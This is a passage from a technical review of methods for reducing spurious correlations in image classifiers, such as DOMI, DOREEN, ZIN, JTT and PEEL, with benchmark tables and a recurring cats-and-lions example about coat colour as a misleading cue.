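A network's features can also be poor at finding pictures that contradict a misleading cue. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of selecting a small, informative part of a dataset. One method scored each picture by its distance from the centre of its class in a network's feature space. This score was used to search for pictures that contradict the cue in the version of UrbanCars where the second object is the misleading cue. Its average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the right pictures first, was 5.2%,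 against 5.0% for a random ranking. Further training of the network on UrbanCars raised average precision only to 6.8%.

Scores based on a network's errors identified these pictures more reliably. Dharmasiri and colleagues did not test DPPs, which compare pictures with one another instead of scoring them one by one. But DOMI also depends on exceptions standing out in the features.

Selecting data can work when the selection separates the two kinds of feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* first trains a deliberately biased network by giving extra weight to the examples it already finds easy. A second network then learns what the first one missed, and the selection uses each picture's difficulty scores from both networks. Selecting 10% of the bird photographs this way raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by 11.3%. The procedure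 still assumes that the misleading feature is the one networks learn first.

### The two-list experiment

Leng and colleagues offer one experiment as direct support for the claim that domain-side correlations are only part of the problem. They train on Rotated Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with one domain for each whole-degree angle from 15° to 75°, or 61 domains in total. They test at 0° and 90°.

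They trained two feature extractors on the same random list of domains, using DANN to learn object features and inverted DANN to learn domain features. With each extractor's features, they used a DPP to choose five domains, then trained a new model on those domains. To measure how strongly each model responded to rotation, they summed the similarities between its average features for every pair of the 61 domains. The sum was 1382.0 for the list chosen with domain features and 1201.8 for the list chosen with object features. If the sum counts each pair once, the average similarities are 0.76 and 0.66.

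The first model was therefore less sensitive to rotation, but its test accuracy was lower. Leng and colleagues conclude that an object-side correlation must have reduced its accuracy.

This evidence is indirect, since nobody identified the object-side feature. High similarity is also ambiguous, because a model that extracts little information of any kind produces similar features for every input and classifies badly. The test is also a poor match for the claim because it changes the angle but keeps the same kinds of clothes, so a clothing cue that worked in training should mostly still work. In the cats and lions example, this is like photographing the same mix of breeds in snow.

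Leng and colleagues suggest that DANN had not trained for long enough, so its "object" features still contained information about the angle. If so, the list chosen with those features would have been diverse in both object and angle, and its advantage could have come from either.

### Benchmark results

The main experiments compare random selection of domains with level one alone and with both levels. On the rotated digits of Rotated MNIST and the rotated clothes, each method trained on five domains at a time. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

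| Dataset | Method | Random domains | Level one | Both levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | MatchDG | 82.0 | 84.3 | 83.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | DANN | 76.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | Fish | 65.2 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| Rotated Fashion MNIST | MatchDG | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.8 |
| Rotated Fashion MNIST | DANN | 40.9 | 41.7 | 43.4 |
| Rotated Fashion MNIST | Fish | 33.2 | 34.5 | 35.8 |

Level one raised accuracy in all six cases, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Level two added as much as 1.7 points on the clothing dataset, but on the digit dataset it slightly lowered accuracy with MatchDG and DANN and barely changed it with Fish. In a later workshop version, Leng and colleagues report improvements for five methods on the same two datasets.

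Their explanation is that the clothes have a strong object-side correlation and the digits a weak one, so discarding batches of digits mostly wastes data. But neither dataset has a labelled object-side cue, so the only evidence of a strong correlation in the clothes is that level two helped. The comparison also lacks a run that kept the same number of batches at random, so some of the gain on clothes could come from training on less data. With DANN, keeping fewer batches narrowed the gap between the best test accuracy during training and the final test accuracy, which suggests less overfitting, though it is unclear to what.

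The third dataset is iWildCam, the camera-trap photographs from WILDS. Leng and colleagues tested only Fish on it and measured macro F1, which weights each species' score equally, so rare animals count as much as common ones. Macro F1 rose from 22.0 with random domains to 22.8 with level one and 23.4 with both levels.

The 22.0 comes from Shi and colleagues, who also report that ordinary training (ERM) scored 25.1 in their own run and 31.0 in the benchmark's published results. The method therefore did worse than ordinary training both before and after DOMI improved it. Leng and colleagues acknowledge a much higher computing load on this dataset. They also warn that diverse selection could harm MatchDG and DANN there, because some cameras have fewer than 20 photographs and others more than 2,000.

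### DOREEN: diverse features instead of diverse data

*Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was co-written by DOMI's first author. Unlike DOMI, it keeps all the data and encourages the network to learn more varied features. Its method, DOREEN, has two phases. The first learns as many useful features as possible, including misleading ones. The second trains a classifier on those features with a domain generalisation method such as IRM or VREx, which is supposed to pick out the reliable ones.

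The motivation came from tracking feature diversity during ordinary training on coloured digits. The researchers measured diversity with the Vendi score, which behaves like a count of distinct features. It is 1 if all the features are identical and equals the number of features if they are completely dissimilar. The score rose briefly and then fell, and so did accuracy on the shifted test data.

DOREEN trains two or more networks side by side and rewards them for having dissimilar features. For two networks, the loss for network $k$ can be written as

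$$L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(\omega_k, \Phi_k) - \alpha \det K\big([\Phi_1(X)\ \ \Phi_2(X)]\big)$$

where $\omega_k$ is the network's classifier, $X$ is a random sample of training pictures, and $K$ contains the similarities between all the features of both networks. (The paper prints a plus sign, which with a positive $\alpha$ would reward similar features, contrary to the stated aim.) This is the determinant from the DPP again, now applied to features instead of domains or batches. After training, DOREEN joins the two sets of features together.

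Two earlier methods, BONSAI and FeAT, look for new features in the examples that the current network gets wrong. This fails when a misleading cue predicts the training labels almost perfectly, because few errors remain to learn from. If no training cat is tan, a network that uses colour makes no mistakes. DOREEN can still push its second network to use the mane and face, provided that the reward for diversity exceeds the resulting increase in training loss.

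The researchers tested this on three versions of ColoredMNIST. In the first, colour predicts the label better than shape does in training. In the second, shape is the better predictor, and in the third, colour is an extremely strong cue. The table gives test accuracy in percent with VREx in the second phase:

| First phase | Colour more predictive | Shape more predictive | Extreme colour cue |
|---|---|---|---|
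| ERM | 66.0 | 81.2 | 49.0 |
| BONSAI | 70.3 | 82.6 | – |
| FeAT | 70.8 | 84.7 | 49.7 |
| DOREEN | 69.6 | 85.6 | 56.7 |

DOREEN's clearest advantage is in the last column, as the theory predicts, although 56.7% is not far above chance. Another method that rewards diversity within a single network came within about 1.4 points of DOREEN on all three versions, a gap smaller than its own variation between runs.

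The second phase matters more than the first in these data. When the researchers used ordinary training for the second phase as well, DOREEN's accuracy on the first version was 17.7%, compared with 12.4% for ERM features. The classifier still relied on colour even though the shape features were available.

The gains were smaller on real photographs. With VREx, DOREEN raised macro F1 on iWildCam from 28.8 to 30.5 and worst-region accuracy on satellite images from 33.1% to 34.6%. Accuracy on tumour slides from different hospitals rose from 71.6% to 78.0%, but both figures varied by more than six points between runs.

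Other work suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* compared networks trained with a penalty that pushed them apart with networks that differed only in their random starting points. The penalty produced substantially better features for shifted image data, but in language modelling, none of the variants tested did better than random starting points.

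### Why diversity alone is not enough

A set of classifiers can be diverse without including an accurate one. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) proves that for $n$ test images in two classes, there can be $2n - 1$ classifiers that all fit the training data, agree pairwise on at most half of the test images, and have at most 50% accuracy on them.

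An example with two test pictures shows why. One classifier is wrong about only the first picture, another about only the second, and a third about both. Each pair agrees on at most one picture, so the three are as diverse as the condition requires, but none gets both pictures right.

Benoit and colleagues also tested D-BAT and DivDis, two methods that train several classifiers to fit the labelled data but disagree on extra, unlabelled pictures. The tests assumed that someone then picks the best classifier, so the results are a best case. D-BAT worked best when the misleading cue always pointed to the wrong class in the unlabelled pictures, and DivDis worked best when the cue was right half the time. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 points. As the cue became fully reliable in the unlabelled pictures, both methods fell to chance. Unlabelled pictures with the same mix of breeds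 as the training set would therefore do little to stop a classifier from relying on coat colour.

The network's architecture and pretraining also mattered, with the best choice beating the second best by 10 to 20 points. Training more classifiers did not close the gap. On bird photographs where background and class were perfectly correlated in training, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five classifiers.

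Leng, Chen and colleagues reply that DOREEN's second phase solves this problem by selecting the invariant features. That works for coloured digits, where the link between colour and label changes across the training domains. But VREx cannot reject coat colour if its link to the label is the same in every domain, even when DOREEN has also supplied features for the mane and face.

In a second phase, the DOREEN experiments replaced VREx with retraining the final classifier on additional data in which the misleading correlation did not hold. On the tumour slides, ordinary ERM features then reached 95.1%, compared with 71.6% under VREx, and DOREEN's features reached 96.9%. The extra data accounted for far more of the improvement than the richer features did. On iWildCam, however, the same retraining scored lower than VREx with either set of features.

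## Other information that can expose object-side correlations

DOMI and DOREEN use images, class labels and domain labels. In principle, these are not enough to tell whether a feature like coat colour is stable, because two causal models that differ in which feature is stable can produce the same training data. A method that removes the colour cue therefore needs either more information or an assumption that happens to be true.

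### Two explanations of the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example that fits coloured digits. The label is 0 or 1. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time and its colour matches 85% of the time. The data come from two domains in equal parts, and two different explanations fit the mixture:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shape is stable:** shape matches the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
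| Colour matches the label | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| **Colour is stable:** shape matches the label | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour matches the label | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Under either explanation, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of the mixture, and each of the other combinations also has the same frequency under both. Someone who sees only the mixture therefore cannot tell which explanation is true. With domain labels they can in this case, because only one feature is equally reliable in both domains.

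They would not settle it for coat colour, whose reliability does not change with the domain either. Moving the same animals to new backgrounds would not help, because Mahajan and colleagues' proof that causal features cannot be identified also covers data with interventions on the domain.

Lin and colleagues also prove a general version for data without domain labels. Whenever the spurious features are related to the label, the same distribution can come from another causal model in which at least one of those features is stable. Alavi gives a short argument for why this limits every classifier. In a picture of a tan animal with a cat's face, the two features point to different labels. The right answer is "cat" if the face is the stable feature and "lion" if the coat is. Either answer is right under exactly one of the two models, so a classifier's accuracies on such pictures under the two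 models always add up to 100%.

Lin and colleagues tested this on two sets of coloured digits, one built from each explanation. In the test data, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) creates artificial domains from an early model's behaviour, and "learning from failure" gives more weight to examples that a first network finds hard. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

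| Method | Domain labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

The training distribution was the same in both cases for the methods without domain labels, and each method learned much the same rule both times. EIIL relied on shape and the other two relied on colour, so each did well only where the feature it relied on was the correct one.

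### What the extra information has to do

ZIN, the method Lin and colleagues propose, uses an extra variable $Z$ recorded with each picture, such as the time or place. It uses $Z$ to split the data into artificial domains, two by default, choosing the split that makes the current features look least stable. At the same time, it trains the features to predict equally well across those domains.

Two conditions decide whether this can work. For every split $\rho$ of the data by $Z$, the causal features must stay stable:

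$$H(Y \mid X_c, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_c)$$

And for each spurious feature $X_s$, some split must expose it:

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0$$

Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are each necessary and together sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the causal features from a given list. The background fails the exposure condition for coat colour, because colour predicts the label equally well indoors and on grassland.

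The region where a photograph was taken might expose an object-side correlation. Suppose all lions are tan, 2% of cats are tan in one region and 18% in another, and both regions have equal numbers of cats and lions. A tan animal is then a lion with probability 0.98 in the first region and 0.85 in the second, so splitting the data by region shows that the correlation between colour and label is unstable. Mane and face still give the right answer in both regions. Nobody has to record coat colour or even suspect that it matters, but the mix of breeds has to vary with something in the recorded data.

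The stability condition rules out variables that cause the label or result from it. In a land-cover task with satellite data, ZIN reached 66.1% on an unseen continent when $Z$ was location and 62.5% when it was climate, against 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower result for climate to the fact that climate partly indicates what grows on the land.

Another test is closer to the coat colour example because the misleading feature belongs to the person in the picture. The task was to recognise smiling in celebrity photographs in which smiling correlated with gender. ZIN had no gender labels but could use other recorded attributes, such as youth and eyeglasses. With one attribute, its worst accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. This rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. One of the seven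 attributes, high cheekbones, is a questionable choice because smiling lifts the cheeks, so the attribute may be a result of the label.

### Labels for the coat itself

The most direct remedy is to record each animal's coat colour and use it to weight the training data. A training set of 1,000 animals might contain 450 white cats, 50 tan cats and 500 tan lions. Giving the three groups equal total weight makes a tan animal equally likely to be a cat or a lion, so the classifier has to use the mane and the face to tell them apart. A white coat still implies a cat, though, so the classifier could mislabel white lions if they appeared later. No weighting can prevent this because the training set contains no white lions.

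Groups with no training examples become more common as the number of cues grows. In Alavi's cats and dogs experiment, four added cues each matched the correct class 95% of the time, so the expected number of pictures with all four cues wrong was 0.05 in a training set of 8,000. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4% and last-layer retraining reached 43.6%, although both had labels for every cue. Randomising the cues in the pictures raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%.

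If the groups do contain examples, a modest number of labels can be enough. Alavi also tested the blond-hair task, where gender is the misleading cue. Ordinary training reached 44.8% on the worst group, and retraining the last layer with gender labels for about 20,000 validation pictures raised this to 89.9%. Group DRO, which also used labels for the 163,000 training pictures, reached 87.6%. But labels do not guarantee success, since IRM with gender as the domain scored only 34.3%.

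The main limitation is that someone must think of coat colour before labelling it.

### Groups inferred from mistakes

Several methods try to identify the groups from an early model's mistakes. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a network briefly, collects the training pictures it gets wrong, and trains a second network with those pictures weighted more heavily. If the first network relies on colour, it gets the tan cats wrong. Weighting them ten times as heavily would balance the 50 tan cats against the 500 lions.

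The right factor depends on how rare the exceptions are. With a factor of 100, which Alavi used for most datasets, 91% of the tan animals in the weighted data would be cats, so the correlation between colour and class would reverse. JTT also usually relies on group labels in the validation data for tuning.

EIIL also starts from an early model. It divides the training examples into two artificial domains so that the early model's predictions look as unstable as possible across them, then trains a new model to be stable across those domains. If the early model uses colour to classify the tan cats, EIIL would work much like JTT, with one domain collecting the animals that fit the colour rule and the other the exceptions. If the early model instead uses the mane and face, the division makes those features look unstable. This is how EIIL failed on the digits whose colour was the stable feature.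 Lin and colleagues show that a method free to assign each example separately breaks the stability condition.

Both methods have a further problem when the network learns several cues at different times. Suppose a network trained on the urban and country cars has learned the backgrounds, but not the hydrants and cows, by the end of the first stage. It then misclassifies the 400 of the 8,000 training pictures in which the background suggests the wrong class. The hydrant or cow matches the correct class in 380 of those 400, the same 95% as in the whole dataset. Weighting the mistakes more heavily therefore weakens the background cue but leaves the object cue as reliable as before.

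Alavi's rerun of JTT on these cars fits this account. The first-stage network trained for one pass through the data. Compared with ordinary training, JTT shrank the background gap from 8.3 to 1.2 points but widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4. EIIL barely changed either gap. Stopping the first stage at another point would give a different set of mistakes, but class labels alone can't be used to find the right stopping point for a cue that nobody has identified.

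In the cats and lions example, an early network that uses the background would misclassify grassland cats and indoor lions. Only 10% of the grassland cats are tan, the same share as among all cats, so giving the misclassified images extra weight would not weaken the correlation between colour and class.

The table gives Alavi's worst-group accuracies, in percent, for three standard tasks:

| Method | Group labels used | Birds, background | Cars, two cues | Blond hair, gender |
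|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| EIIL | none | 76.8 | 25.1 | 44.4 |
| JTT | validation | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 |
| ShortcutProbe | none | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
| Last layer retrained | validation | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |

The JTT figure for birds is below the published 86.7% because the original training schedule took too much compute to repeat. ShortcutProbe's good results show that a method can succeed on particular datasets despite the impossibility result. It searches a trained network's features for directions that act as shortcuts and retrains the last layer to avoid them, using only class labels on held-out pictures. But it did not improve results on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with misleading locations, so its assumptions do not always hold.

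### Concepts instead of mistakes

Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* that methods that rely on a first model's errors assume that this model has learned the misleading cue. Their method, CoBalT, looks for recurring visual elements without using the class labels. A network groups the patches of each picture into regions and assigns each region to the nearest entry in a learned dictionary of "concepts". In photographs of birds, one concept corresponded to trees and another to water.

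A separate classifier then trains on resampled data. To draw a picture, the procedure picks a concept $c$ at random, then a class $y$ within it with probability

$$p_{c,y} = \frac{|T_{c,y}|^{-\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} |T_{c,y'}|^{-\lambda}}$$

and then a random picture from $T_{c,y}$, the pictures of that class that contain the concept. The default value of $\lambda$ is 1.

Suppose "tan fur" were a concept with 50 cats and 500 lions. The rule as printed would draw cats from it 91% of the time, which overcorrects the imbalance and reverses the correlation, as a JTT factor of 100 does. Drawing cats and lions equally often would require $\lambda = 0$.

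It is unclear whether the dictionary would have a concept for tan fur. Arefin and colleagues mention "blue bird" and "short beak" as possible concepts, so a concept can in principle include a property of the object. But a cat's coat occupies the same region as the rest of the cat. If the dictionary groups regions by kind of animal, white and tan cats share one entry that contains no lions, and the resampling does not correct for colour. Water behind a bird is easier to capture because it forms its own region.

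The reported results loosely fit this expectation. CoBalT beat earlier methods that don't use group labels by 3% on the waterbird images, where the cue is the background, but was only competitive on the celebrity photographs, where the cue is a property of the person. On the images of urban and country cars, it beat the best method that used group labels by 3%.

### Splitting a dataset into smaller domains

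Domain labels miss coat colour because each one covers animals of both colours. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* therefore divides each dataset further. It distinguishes inter-domain non-causal factors, which differ between datasets, from intra-domain ones, which vary within a dataset. In its example, one dataset shows snowy roads and another dry roads, but both contain mostly white vehicles and few black ones. A discriminator trained to tell the datasets apart will pick up the snow, but vehicle colour does not help it separate them. In 2023, Xu and colleagues had tried to find more of the misleading factors with a multi-view discriminator, but their detector still used one domain label per dataset.

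The new detector replaces those labels with clusters. It averages the network's features over parts of each image and over the whole image, then sorts these averages into $K$ clusters with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so the detector stores a prototype of each cluster and matches new clusters to the old prototypes to keep the labels consistent during training. The rest works as in DANN, except that the discriminator predicts the cluster instead of the dataset. Performance stopped improving at about five clusters.

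The researchers trained on two of three street-scene datasets and tested on the third. The mean average precision, in percent, was:

| Method | Foggy streets | Clear streets | Mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.5 | 37.2 | 24.8 |
| One domain label per dataset | 27.0 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Clusters as domains | 34.8 | 42.3 | 26.4 |
| Clusters and simulated factors | 39.1 | 44.9 | 27.7 |

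The clusters clearly helped, but none of these tests measured reliance on vehicle colour. In a preliminary check on photographs of cars, the clusters mostly separated contexts, such as cars on roads and cars with people. This shows that clustering can recover the surroundings without labels, but not that it can recover a property of the car.

Even if the clusters split the animals perfectly by coat colour, this method would remove most of the information that distinguishes cats from lions along with the colour. In the example of 1,000 animals, the tan cluster would be 91% lions and the white cluster would contain none, so the cluster largely predicts the class. Any marginal alignment has this problem when class proportions are unequal. Class-conditional alignment could remove colour alone, because tan cats and white cats do not differ in mane or face. Someone would still have to choose the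 right split, since K-means might just as easily separate lions by their manes, and alignment would then suppress a causal feature.

The paper acknowledges that no split can help if all the cars are white. For this case, it proposes the "simulated factors" in the last row of the table. These are pixel changes that push the detector towards a random wrong class but are too small for people to notice. They also made the detector more robust to noise. But such small changes don't visibly alter an object's colour, so training on these pictures supplies no examples of the missing colours.

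### Edits that keep the label

Editing pictures can directly supply examples that contradict a spurious correlation. If a program recolours a white cat and keeps the label "cat", the result contradicts the rule that cats are white. Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), does this in a loop. It starts with a list of candidate edits, such as replacing the background, removing an overlay or recolouring, and applies each to held-out pictures. An automatic validator rejects results that no longer show the right class.

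PEEL then measures how much each edit changes the classifier's score, compared with harmless edits such as a horizontal flip. For each edit with a larger effect, it audits 50 accepted examples and discards the edit if the share of spoiled pictures could exceed 15%. Finally, it retrains the classifier on edited pictures, penalizing it for changing its answer after an edit. The loop stops when no remaining edit has more effect than the harmless ones.

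The audit matters because a bad edit teaches the wrong lesson. Suppose an edit gives a white cat a lion's face and leaves the label as "cat". The face now points to the wrong class while the coat points to the right one. Let $\delta$ be the share of accepted edits that reverse the causal feature in this way, $p$ the original reliability of that feature, and $R$ the total salience (log-odds) of the misleading cues that remain. In the logistic version of the additive rule, every group stays correct as long as

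$$\delta < \delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-R}}.$$

With one cue left, $\sigma(R)$ is that cue's reliability. If mane and face predict the class correctly 99% of the time and coat colour does so 95% of the time, editing only the background leaves a tolerance of 4.1%. Editing the coat as well raises it to 50%. If only one animal in ten is a cat, the tolerance with both edits falls to about 9%.

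If an audit of 50 pictures finds no errors, it shows only that the error rate is probably below 5.8%. That bound is too loose for the 4.1% case, and the 15% limit is much looser.

The maximum-margin version is even more sensitive to spoiled edits. If no training picture contradicts the remaining cue, a single spoiled edit can make the classifier ignore the causal feature altogether. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one such edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Adding one real picture of a tan cat to the data would restore some weight to the mane and face.

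Real networks were also sensitive to spoiled edits. When the edits covered only the background, spoiling 5% of them reduced worst-group accuracy on the watermarked bird photographs from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had first predicted a tolerance of 10%. Correcting for the fact that only 21% of the birds were waterbirds lowered the prediction to 3%, but this correction came after the result. In the cats and dogs experiment, accuracy fell gradually instead of collapsing at a threshold.

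### Exact and generated edits

Edits work very well when they are exact. The bird and car pictures are composites, so a program can swap the background or the second object without touching anything else. Other datasets need an image generator. The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task | ERM | Exact edits | Generated edits | Best method with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background and watermark | 66.5 | 98.2 | 78.9 | 89.6 |
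| Birds, background | 74.1 | 94.0 | 80.0 | 92.2 |
| Cars, background and object | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 | 86.9 |
| Blond hair, gender | 44.8 | – | 42.8 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, one location per breed | 55.1 | – | 73.2 | 80.1 |
| Spawrious, several locations per breed | 34.1 | – | 46.5 | 44.1 |

On the bird and car pictures, the generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the kind of background. The only task that did not improve was the one whose misleading feature, gender, belongs to the person. The validator accepted few gender edits, and in an audit of 33 of them, 11 were judged to have changed the hair colour or the person. In one run the procedure kept only edits involving beards and a sports stadium. In the other two it kept none and returned the original classifier.

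The generated edits came from a version called MD-PEEL, which proposes its own candidates. It compares pictures that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong with those it gets right most confidently. A vision-language model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses. Among landbirds, 93% of the pictures in the first set showed water in the background, compared with none in the second. With cats, the first set would probably contain many tan ones, and the descriptions would mention their colour.

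MD-PEEL would then probably discard this finding. It uses a language model to sort the hypotheses into "context" and "property of the object itself", and tests only those about context. Coat colour is a property of the cat, so a filter that works as intended removes $X_{\mathrm{obj}}$ and passes $X_{\mathrm{dom}}$. The filter makes sense because a mane is also a property of the object, and an edit that removed it would spoil the image.

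In practice the filter is not strict. It let through hypotheses about whether a dog was running or standing, and on the hair task it classified blond hair, which was the label, as context. It also let gender through on that task, perhaps because it had a description of the thing to classify, which was hair. A filter instructed to protect "the mane and the face" might likewise treat the coat as context, but whoever wrote that description would already have supplied the missing causal knowledge.

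Even if a hypothesis about a cat's coat were not filtered out, neither editor could recolour the cat. The main editor repaints only what lies outside the object's outline, and a second editor, which changes the whole image, pastes the original object back afterwards. This protection is necessary because without it, the second editor redrew the object in at least 75% of trial edits on the bird and car pictures, and the validator accepted many of the damaged results.

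Alavi also tried to avoid relying on hypotheses by training a network to generate edits that change the classifier's answer while CLIP still recognises the class. In the cat and dog experiment, the network learned to cover the whole animal with a nearly uniform pattern. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that had destroyed the animal, and 92% of such edits in the bird experiment. When a perfect validator replaced CLIP, the network found almost no usable edits.

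For tan cats, the workable version is a list of edits written by hand that includes "recolour the coat". A program would have to outline the coat without the mane, then give cats and lions white or tan coats at random. This would also create the white lions that reweighting cannot supply. The harmless edits would need to be chosen carefully, because PEEL's standard set includes random colour changes. A classifier that relies on coat colour may react to those too, which would make the effect of recolouring the coat harder to detect. A better comparison would be to recolour a tan coat in another shade of tan. Alavi found that controls of this kind, such as swapping one water background for another, eliminated the false alarms that weaker controls let through.
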